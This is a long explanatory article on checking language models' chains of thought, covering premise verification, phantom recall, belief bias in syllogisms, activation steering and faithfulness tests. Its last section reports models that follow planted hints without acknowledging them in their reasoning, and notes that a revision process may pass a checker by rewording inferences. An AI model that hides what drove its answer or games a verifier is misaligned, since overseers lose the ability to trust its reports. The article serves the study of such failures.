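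The example of a contradiction comes from a biomedical question about whether connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) can deliver drugs. One step in the chain was that these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and a later step was that they admit large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT had added the commonsense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the conflict. The chain's final answer, yes, was correct, so checking only the answer would have missed the contradiction.

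After receiving the error, the model wrote a new chain about one kind of connexin channel, Cx43, and this chain passed. But the new formulas still contain the conflict. They state that every connexin hemichannel has the same 1,000-dalton limit, that Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel, that macromolecules pass through Cx43, and that every macromolecule is heavier than 1,000 daltons. The solver finds no contradiction because no formula states that a macromolecule exists, and all of these statements can be true if none exist.

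The untranslatable step came from a tax question. The model had written that "there might be jurisdictional implications", but the solver's language cannot express "might". After the model deleted the remark, the chain passed. Nothing depended on the remark in this case, but the same repair would also remove a caveat that mattered.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three datasets. ProofWriter describes small invented worlds, BioASQ has biomedical questions and research abstracts to answer them from, and SARA has short cases to decide under tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

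| Dataset | Chains | Pass | Pass with no premise search | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers among failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | about 79% |

Feng and colleagues call the share of passing chains with correct answers "precision", although it does not measure whether the steps were sound. A pass is a useful sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but it adds very little on BioASQ, where failing chains reached the right answer nearly as often. Most chains on BioASQ and SARA failed but still had the right answer, so a failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

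Some ProofWriter failures may also come from the choice of logic. Part of the sample uses the closed-world assumption, as RuleTaker does. Z3 does not make that assumption, so a step that relies on it would need an extra premise.

The drop from 45.2% to 3.3% reflects more than unstated common sense, because with the search off, VeriCoT looks for no supporting premises at all, whether in common sense, the question or the documents. Steps that the system classes as background or as taken from a document only have to be consistent with the rest, but every inference has to follow from what the chain has already written. A chain can therefore fail because it used a clue from the problem without copying it out, a gap that a reader with the problem at hand would hardly notice. The low figures do show that very few of these chains are complete proofs on their own.

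Many of the gaps were also easy to fill. Feng and colleagues showed the model the errors and had it revise its chains. Without the premise search, revision raised the pass rates to 30.7% on ProofWriter, 29.7% on BioASQ and 16.1% on SARA. Some of this gain may come from rewording inferences as background statements, which are checked only for consistency. With the search, revision raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

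Feng and colleagues used a language model to rate the added premises. Depending on the dataset, it rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by that text, and 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises as acceptable. It rated only 77% to 81% of the commonsense premises as necessary for the step they supported, so roughly one in five was not needed, and the list includes more than the argument depends on. These ratings are a model's judgments, and a model also produced the translations into formulas. The solver's guarantee covers the formulas but, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, not the original sentences or the truth of the premises.

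*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step as the model writes the chain. The model lists each step's implicit assumptions separately, such as "a father is a parent". A solver then checks the step, and the model rewrites it if it scores too low. The paper reports the share of steps that failed verification, which is a less strict test than requiring whole chains to pass. Before any rewriting, this share ranged from 25% to 65% on ProofWriter across seven models. GPT-5-nano had the lowest share, so about a quarter of its steps failed even though it answered every question correctly. Rewriting usually lowered the share, but not always. On SARA, it cut GPT-4o-mini's share from 33% to 11% but raised Gemini 2.5's from 55% to 68%.

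### Telling a bad premise from a bad inference

Once a step's premises are written out, a checker can test separately whether they are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for puzzles that models have probably seen in training. They wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers. In one classic puzzle, an ant at each corner of a triangle chooses a direction at random, and the solver must find the chance that two of them collide. The answer is 3/4, because the ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still answered 3/4.

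The calculation in these answers is valid, but it starts from the premise that each ant picks one of two directions, which is true of the original puzzle and false of the altered one. One model made this substitution explicitly, writing that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such errors *phantom recall*, meaning that the model reproduces a remembered solution that no longer fits.

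They divided 50 chains from five small open models into sentences, and sorted the sentences into five types.

| Type of step | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Correct | Correct, and follows | 46–51% |
| Deductive failure | Correct | Incorrect | 25–35%, together with compounded failure |
| Compounded failure | Incorrect | Incorrect | See above |
| Fortuitous correctness | Incorrect | Correct by coincidence | Under 6% |
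| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or an earlier finding | None | 17–19% |

Deductive failure is a clear case of bad inference. Compounded failure is less clear because it covers two different mistakes. One is reasoning validly from a false premise to a false conclusion, as in the ant calculation. The other is reasoning badly from a false premise, which can't be fixed by correcting the premise alone. A further label partly separates the two by distinguishing a *consequential error*, a conclusion that is wrong because its premise was wrong, from a *general logical fallacy*, an invalid inference.

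Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also sorted the flawed premises by where they came from:

- *Evidence misrepresentation* (18–22%): the premise distorts or invents a clue.
- *Insufficient evidence* (24–27%): the premise is correct but does not support the conclusion.
- *Unsupported assumption* (21–23%): the model adds something the clues do not give.
- *Cascading error* (17–20%): the premise is a wrong conclusion from an earlier step.
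- *Faulty postulate* (13–15%): the model states an assumption that it derived incorrectly from earlier information.

The largest group, insufficient evidence, should not be listed as a premise error. If the premise is true but the conclusion does not follow, the error is in the inference or in a premise the model left out. This group makes up about a quarter of the listed premise errors, so the figures overstate how often the models started from something false.

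To sort more chains than people could read, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the same scheme. Its labels matched the human annotators' 71% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 91% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that the human guidelines define the types by whether the conclusion is correct, whereas GPT-4o had to assume that the premise is true and decide whether the conclusion follows. Under GPT-4o's test, the ant calculation counts as "fortuitous correctness" because its conclusion follows from its wrong premise, even though its answer is wrong. This test is better suited to separating premises from inferences, but it needs type names that describe validity. Whatever the reason for the gap, 71% agreement is too low for differences of a few points between models or error types to mean much.

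The stronger models in the study, which date from October 2024 to May 2025, solved nearly all the original puzzles but far fewer of the altered ones. OpenAI's o3 solved the most altered puzzles, at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes the same behavior in o3 and Qwen3-32B, which gave the familiar solution to altered mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

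Newer models still had the problem in 2026, but to very different degrees. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 30%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 98% to 91%. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the worse it tended to do on the altered version, which suggests that the wrong premise came from memory. None of the models used extended reasoning, so they might score higher with a long chain of thought.

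### Many premises fit the same gap

A misread clue is easy to identify because it appears in the chain. When a premise is missing, the checker has to choose one, and logic alone does not determine which. Suppose a step goes from A to B. The weakest premise that closes the gap is "if A, then B", the kind of sentence Achilles writes in his notebook for the Tortoise. Every other premise that closes the gap entails this conditional, and whatever it contains beyond that comes from the person or program reconstructing the step.

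The short version of Omar's chain is "Maya is Omar's 19-year-old daughter, so she qualifies." The missing premise might be that the holder's children qualify if they are under 21, if they are under 25, or at any age. Each of these makes the step valid. They give different results for Omar's 23-year-old son, Leo, but the chain does not mention him.

A system like VeriCoT would choose the limit of 21, because it looks for premises in the policy and discards any that conflict with what it has established. If the model had actually used a limit of 25, the check would replace that false premise with a true one and pass the chain. Something similar could happen in Charlie's case, where step 3 mentions children who are "18 or younger" and VeriCoT supports it with the document's clause about children under 21. A model that wrongly used 18 as the limit would write the same step and pass, but it would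 give the wrong answer about a 20-year-old.

How much detail to fill in is also a choice. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek v3.2 filled the gap between a premise and a claim with one, two or three intermediate steps, depending on how many the researchers requested. They also had it write premises that contradicted the same claim or left it unsupported. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a system that makes this choice easier to see. For each question, a solver tries to prove both the proposed answer and its negation, and identifies the links missing from each proof. A language model then judges only whether those links are reasonable. This narrows the language model's role, but two different sets of links could still both seem reasonable.

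Searching for supporting premises can also overlook a fact that counts against the step. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. Six preferred walking under every phrasing of the question. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, without any written reasoning, but a chain for the wrong answer could read "The car wash is 100 metres away, so walk." A premise search could support this step with "short distances are best walked", which many judges would accept as common sense. The step ignores the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, and searching only for premises that would make the conclusion follow gives no reason to mention it.

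The list of premises is useful whatever the model assumed, because the premises are together sufficient for the conclusion. Feng and colleagues describe their list roughly as what a reader must accept in order to accept the argument, but "must" is too strong, since someone who rejects one premise might still reach the same conclusion from others. If Omar finds the clause about children under 21 in his policy, and the other premises are true, he can rely on the conclusion that Maya qualifies, however the model arrived at it. If he finds that the clause is wrong, he can no longer rely on this argument, but he has not shown that the conclusion is false or that the model ever used the clause. Asking the model about Leo would be a better way to find out which limit it was using.

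## Whether the same rule is applied when the content changes

Asking about Leo tests a premise. A researcher can test an inference rule by keeping an argument's form fixed and changing its subject. Generalized modus ponens applies equally to insurance, cats and invented words, so a model that follows it should give the same verdict on every argument of that form. Unlike the alterations to the puzzles in *Phantom Recall*, which led to new correct answers, changing the subject here affects only how believable the statements are.

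Most of this research uses syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each sentence relates two groups with "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". The four examples below show each combination of validity and believability.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are mammals. So all labradors are mammals. | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are cats. So all labradors are cats. |
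| **Invalid** | All dogs are mammals. All labradors are mammals. So all labradors are dogs. | All dogs are mammals. All cats are mammals. So all cats are dogs. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form. In the invalid row, every premise is true, but the premises establish only that two groups are mammals, not how the groups relate to each other. In the valid row, the argument with a false conclusion must also have a false premise, here "All dogs are cats". If a model rejects this argument, the false premise may be the reason, although the question concerns only the inference.

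Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define the content effect (CE) as the average gain in accuracy when belief points to the correct verdict. With A for accuracy on a group of arguments, the formula is

CE = ½ [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

Without written reasoning, the open model Qwen2.5-32B judged 100% of the valid believable arguments correctly but only 60.92% of the valid unbelievable ones. It was right about 98.04% of the invalid unbelievable arguments and 67.50% of the invalid believable ones. Its content effect was therefore

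½ [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = ½ (39.08 + 30.54) = 34.81 percentage points

or 0.348 on the paper's scale, where 1 means that believability alone determines the verdict. The model accepted almost a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions and only 2% of those with false ones. The 1,280 syllogisms in the dataset cover the same 64 types of premise pair in the believable and unbelievable conditions, so form is unlikely to explain the gap. Belief was affecting a judgement that the model presented as purely logical.

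A content effect of zero is much less informative, because a model that answered "valid" every time would score zero without applying any inference rule.

### Belief bias and SemEval-2026 Task 11

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard showed that people often accept invalid syllogisms when they believe the conclusions, a tendency known as *belief bias*. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported similar behaviour in large language models (*Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, 2022), both on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, where the solver picks which cards to turn over to test a conditional statement. In 2025, Balappanawar and colleagues extended the finding to several rules of propositional logic.

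SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made the content effect the subject of Task 11 in 2026. The organisers released 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost evenly among the four groups. One of them starts from the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the correct verdict is "invalid". For the main English contest, teams then judged a separate set of 191 syllogisms. The organisers ranked them by

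score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

with accuracy and CE both in percentage points. A perfect system scores 100.

The competition's CE differs from the one above. It averages the sizes of the gaps between believable and unbelievable arguments and of those between valid and invalid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" also raises it. For example, in one system from Akinfaderin and Diallo's *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translated each syllogism into a formula and the solver Z3 gave the verdict. The system was right about 50.5% of the valid believable arguments, 53.9% of the valid unbelievable ones, and 97% to 98% of the invalid arguments, whether believable or not. Its competition CE was 26.28, but the formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues gives about −2 points for the same accuracies. The system's strong tendency to answer "invalid" had almost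 nothing to do with belief. It arose because translation errors usually make a valid argument invalid and rarely make an invalid one valid.

The table compares systems that leave the verdict to a separate program with systems in which the model decides it. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash both ways, and Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did the same with the much smaller Qwen3 4B. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms that replace real things with abstract placeholders. The last row comes from 500 of the training examples. The scores are rounded.

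| System | What gives the verdict | Accuracy (%) | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a lookup table | The table | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | The model | 98.43 | 2.13 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with placeholders | The model | 96.34 | 2.15 | 45 |
| Qwen3 4B with a theorem prover | The prover | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39 |
| Qwen3 4B alone | The model | 84.17 | 14.67 | 22 |

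At least nine of the 35 entries in the main contest had perfect scores. In the system by Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini rewrites each syllogism with letters, for example as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A program then identifies the type of each sentence and the position of the term that the premises share. It checks whether this combination is one of the 24 valid ones out of 256 possible. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 with a lookup of the 24 forms.

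These systems separate form from content very well because they are designed to. The language model only translates, and the table has no words about dogs or mammals. They also show why the absence of a content effect is weak evidence about rules. Looking up a form in a list gives the right verdict whatever the subject, but it involves none of the inferences in a textbook proof. A correct proof printed beside the verdict would therefore not describe how the system reached it.

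Content can still affect the verdict when a solver checks validity, because a language model first has to translate the argument into logic. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of models and prompts vote on each syllogism and used the solver Z3 to decide the 3–2 votes. In cross-validation on the 960 training syllogisms, this gave an accuracy of 94.3%, a CE of 2.85 and a score of 41.88. Z3 overturned the majority 30 times and was wrong in 11 cases. In all 11, it rejected a valid argument that the language model had mistranslated, and eight of the 11 had unbelievable content. One began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which the model had translated as an ordinary "no" sentence. The model may have parsed absurd statements less accurately, but 11 cases are too few to establish this.

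When Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, judge the finished formulas in place of the prover, its accuracy (79.22%) and CE (20.21) were both worse than when it judged the English sentences. The formulas still used words such as "computer" as predicate names, so the subject matter remained visible.

### How much of the effect is noise

The competition's formula punishes small errors severely. Gemini 3 Flash alone made only a handful of mistakes but scored less than half as much as a perfect system. Kartáč and colleagues calculated the CE that an unbiased model would show by chance. If a model has the same true accuracy *a* in every group, its measured accuracies still differ a little because each group is small. With N arguments per group, the expected CE is approximately

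200 √(a(1 − a) / πN)

The test set has about 48 arguments per group. For an unbiased model with 98% accuracy, the formula gives a CE of about 2.3, which is enough to cut the model's score to less than half of the maximum. Gemini's CE of 2.13 is therefore no larger than chance would produce. Only four submissions had a CE significantly above that of a simulated unbiased model.

Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable. Muhamad and colleagues give this example of Gemini accepting a conclusion because it is plausible:

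> No bikes are cars.
> Every bike is a vehicle.
> So some vehicles are bikes.

The official answer is "invalid". But the competition follows Aristotle in assuming that every group it mentions has members. On that assumption, the second premise alone entails the conclusion, since there are bikes and all of them are vehicles. The argument is invalid only as a *syllogism*, because a syllogism must link the two terms of its conclusion through a third term. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument of the same form, about birds, fish and animals, among their own system's errors and noted that it is logically valid. Gemini's answer may reflect background knowledge about bikes, but it may equally reflect correct reasoning.

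Kartáč and colleagues traced ten of their system's 21 errors on the practice data to wrong labels. For example, one argument was labeled invalid even though its conclusion, that there are no birds that can fly, follows from its premises, "all animals are flightless" and "every bird is an animal."

A second contest added irrelevant sentences to each syllogism and required systems to pick out the premises that entail the conclusion. This is closer to how an annotator links a conclusion to its premises. Gemini 3 Flash alone achieved an F1 score of 98.94% for the premises and 95.78% accuracy on validity. Qwen3 4B scored 64.11% on a practice set for the same contest, and 87.77% with a prover. The program removed one premise at a time and kept each one whose removal made the proof fail.

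For short syllogisms in English, a strong model from the start of 2026 showed no clear content effect, while small models still showed one. This result doesn't show how strong models handle long chains of reasoning, where a step's form is harder to recognise and no one has laid out its premises in advance.

### Validity and plausibility inside the network

To find out why belief affects these judgements, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the activations of ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, each with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. In one task, the models judged whether syllogisms were valid or invalid, and in another, whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false.

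For each layer, the researchers took the activations just before the model's answer. They averaged those that preceded "valid", averaged those that preceded "invalid", and subtracted one average from the other:

validity direction = mean("valid") − mean("invalid")

The validity direction is calculated from the model's own verdicts, including the wrong ones, because it is meant to capture what the model treats as valid. The plausibility direction is calculated the same way for "true" and "false".

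The researchers steered the models to check whether the directions affected their answers. They added the validity direction to a model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". This changed almost nothing in the early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in the late layers. Steering with the plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

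The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between about 0.5 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B in the layers where steering worked. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. Those similarities were much closer to zero, between −0.17 and 0.13.

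Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could also turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity direction could turn "false" into "true". In nine of the ten models, the researchers could reverse more than three quarters of the answers this way in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, they could reverse about half at most.

Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 model-prompt combinations, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017), after controlling for whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

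This is good evidence that the models do not keep the two judgements apart when they answer, but weaker evidence that they confuse the concepts of validity and truth. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and the steering works in late layers, close to the choice of the answer word, so part of the shared direction might represent approval. The comparison tasks show that not every two-way choice produces the same direction, but they do not rule out this explanation, because neither "harmless" nor the name of a broader category expresses agreement with a statement as "true" does. Work on syllogism circuits and logic subspaces tries to locate the parts of the network that carry out the inference, which this experiment does not do.

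### The effect of written reasoning

Writing out the reasoning usually made the content effect smaller. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | CE, direct answer | CE, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 |

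Qwen3-32B's direct answers already showed little bias, and reasoning did not reduce it further. In Qwen2.5-32B, most of the bias that remained after reasoning came from invalid arguments with true conclusions. The model judged 86.67% of these correctly, compared with 100% of invalid arguments with false conclusions. A chain that ends in a true statement can therefore still contain a step that the model would have rejected if the content were different.

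The similarity between the validity and plausibility directions did not differ significantly between direct and reasoned answers. Written reasoning therefore seems to reduce the bias without separating validity from plausibility inside the network. The model may work out the verdict step by step in the text, leaving belief less influence on the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues cannot confirm this from their data because they examined the activations only just before the answer. They suggest tracking both directions through the whole chain of reasoning.

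Not every kind of written reasoning helps. Akinfaderin and Diallo gave Llama 4 Maverick seven solved syllogisms as examples, and its competition CE was 3.83. With examples that spelled out the reasoning step by step, the CE rose to 10.11, even though one example included an explicit warning against accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable.

### Steering against the content effect

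If validity and plausibility share a direction, pushing the activations away from plausibility might make a model more logical. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation during the validity task, subtracted the average during the true-or-false task, and added one and a half times the result at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy barely changed, rising from 81.62% to 82.21%. The steered model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended much less on plausibility. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, so these figures are close to a best case.

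Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, generated about 16,000 syllogisms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They used 2,400 to find a steering direction and another 2,400 to test it. The direction is the average activation before correct verdicts minus the average before incorrect ones. They added it about three quarters of the way through the network, with a strength chosen for each model.

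Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, improved the most. Its accuracy rose from 58.17% to 73.56%, and its CE fell from 44.04 to 6.35. In Gemma 2 9B, CE fell from 8.46 to 1.92, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 85.00% to 83.27%. Two of the eight models did not improve at any strength when they answered without examples.

These CE figures, like the competition's, include any general preference for one verdict. Valentino and colleagues found that steering a model in one direction usually made it more accurate on valid arguments, and steering it in the opposite direction made it more accurate on invalid ones. Steering therefore works partly by changing how often the model answers "valid". Some of the improvement may come from correcting a model that gives that answer too often, and have little to do with belief.

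For the two models that had not responded, the researchers varied the steering with each argument. A program finds the stored training-set activations most similar to those for the new argument, then steers towards "valid" if most of them came from valid arguments and towards "invalid" otherwise. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its CE fell from 17.50 to 4.04. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy did not change, and its CE fell slightly.

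In the Llama result, the vote among stored examples is itself a judgement of validity, and it relies on correct labels from the training set. The experiment still shows that Llama's activations contained information about validity that it did not use in its answers. A model can therefore have the information it needs to tell a valid form from an invalid one and still answer based on the content.

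The side effects were small in some models and considerable in others. Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Steering raised it by about 2% for Llama 3.2 1B on English and by 12% for Gemma 2 9B on Chinese. They also tested three steered models on two other reasoning tasks:

| Model | PrOntoQA, before and after | Rulebreakers, before and after |
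|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

On PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's dataset, where guessing would give about 50% accuracy, the direction raised accuracy by only three or four points, and it lowered Gemma's by ten. A direction that represented following inference rules in general should have helped more, so this one seems to be tied largely to syllogisms.

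### When background knowledge is the better guide

Rulebreakers tests whether a model notices when strict logic and sensible inference come apart. Here is an argument of that kind:

> Ana is in Lisbon or somewhere in Portugal.
> She is not in Portugal.
> So she is in Lisbon.

This argument has the form of a disjunctive syllogism, but anyone who knows where Lisbon is will reject the conclusion. That is reasonable, because the unstated premise that Lisbon is in Portugal makes the two stated premises incompatible. A model steered to ignore content would be worse at noticing this conflict, and Gemma's lower score is consistent with that.

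In everyday use, people seldom want to know whether an argument is logically valid. Omar, for example, wants to know whether Maya qualifies. If a chain concluded that all labradors are cats, it would be sensible to look for the false premise, and rejecting the whole argument would do no harm. Models may have learned to treat arguments this way from their training text. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so the training text contains few valid arguments with false premises and does little to teach models to distinguish validity from truth.

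The defence only partly excuses the results above. The instructions told the models to answer "valid" if the conclusion follows from the premises and "invalid" otherwise, so a model that judged whether the conclusion was true was doing a different task. Accepting an invalid argument with a true conclusion is also more serious than rejecting a valid one with an absurd premise, because a reader who sees a true conclusion has no reason to recheck the step. If the model later uses the same step to reach a conclusion nobody can check, the error will go unnoticed.

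Some of these acceptances can be read more charitably. A model that accepts "All dogs are mammals. All labradors are mammals. So all labradors are dogs" may have recalled that all labradors are dogs and used that fact as an unstated premise. The conclusion would then follow trivially, and the inference would be sound. But a chain that presented the conclusion as following from the two statements about mammals would misstate the model's basis for accepting it.

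## Whether the stated premises and steps produced the answer

A reader cannot tell from a chain of thought alone whether its premises led the model to the answer or the model chose them to suit an answer it already had. To find out, researchers change the question, the text of the chain or the network's activations, and see whether the answer changes.

### Hints that the model does not mention

In a hint test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and then asks it again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic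 ran the test on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

A hint that changes the answer is in effect an unstated premise. In one of the imaginary chains about Omar's family, Omar had mentioned that he was sure Leo qualified, and the model wrote that the age limit was 25. Its actual grounds were closer to "Omar is sure, and he probably knows", which it never wrote. A hint test would detect this, because without Omar's remark the model would presumably have said that Leo does not qualify. The test would miss the similar case of Maya, because it counts only changed answers and the answer for her would be the same without the remark.

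More recent figures are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The share of each model's cases in which it acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

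These percentages also depend on which judge reads the chains. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of all cases, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found one in 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reran the tests in 2026, found that the choice of judge was another likely cause. It gave the same R1 chains to two judges. The older one, Claude 3 Opus, came close to Anthropic's figure, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the chains as far more faithful. The judges had to decide from the text whether the model had relied on the hint, which is hard when the text mentions the hint and also gives other arguments for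 the answer.

Redwood Research ran its tests on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. All thirty followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic had written in the safety reports for some newer models that they hardly used such hints any more. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But for many of the newest models, developers release only a summary of the chain, so a hint may appear in the full chain but not in the summary.

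All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. In some cases, a model may not have mentioned a correct hint because it didn't use it, since a model can sometimes solve the problem by itself on a second attempt. When Redwood Research dropped the questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points.

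People who read only the final answer may miss even premises that the model wrote in its chain. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chains and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the chain but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search is crude because the word lists include ordinary terms such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain may contain by chance. But such words appeared only in the answer in just 0.5% of cases.

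### Removing or editing the chain

Hint tests are used to find premises missing from the text. To test the stated premises, a researcher can alter the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through the chain, the later sentences did not change it. They also inserted mistakes into chains to see whether the mistakes changed the answer.

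Reasoning that a model writes after reaching an answer is called *post hoc*. Lanham and colleagues caution that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might apply Omar's policy to Maya inside the network, reach "yes", and then write out the same reasoning. Truncating the written reasoning would leave the answer unchanged, even though the text correctly describes how the model reached it.

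In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models most often gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on questions where they strongly favoured one answer from the start. Unfaithful chains were more common where that initial preference was weak. This is evidence that the share of answers that stay the same without a chain is a poor measure of faithfulness.

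Editing a premise and editing an inference test different things. Suppose a researcher changes line 3 of Omar's example to "The holder's children under 18 qualify for cover", deletes line 4 and lets the model finish. If the model concludes that Maya does not qualify, its answer depended on the edited limit. If it still concludes that she qualifies, it may have ignored the edited limit, or detected the conflict with Omar's question and used the correct limit without stating the correction.

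To edit the inference, the researcher leaves lines 1 to 3 unchanged, changes line 4 to "So Maya does not qualify for cover", and asks for the final answer. If the model answers "no", it has used the written conclusion without checking it against the premises. If it answers "yes", it has either worked out the conclusion again or kept an answer it reached earlier. An edit in the middle of the chain can change both an inference and a premise. For example, "Maya is 19, so she is over 21" in line 2 is a bad inference that also gives line 4 a false premise.

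Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, removed and edited the reasoning chains of five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models' developers trained them to follow requests but not to write long chains of reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from clues about an order, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable.

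In one test, the researchers replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes, such as adding a "not", so that the chain implied the opposite answer. They used 50 correct answers for each model and task. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged across their results for the five models.

| Task | Chain removed | Chain edited |
|---|---|---|
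| Anachronisms | 7% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 32% |
| Sports | 24% | 36% |
| Social acceptability | 1% | 18% |

Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to these changes. This description fits the first column but not the second. On anachronisms, the models hardly ever needed the chain to reach their answer, but they usually followed a chain that pointed to the other answer. A model can therefore not need its written premises and still be influenced by them.

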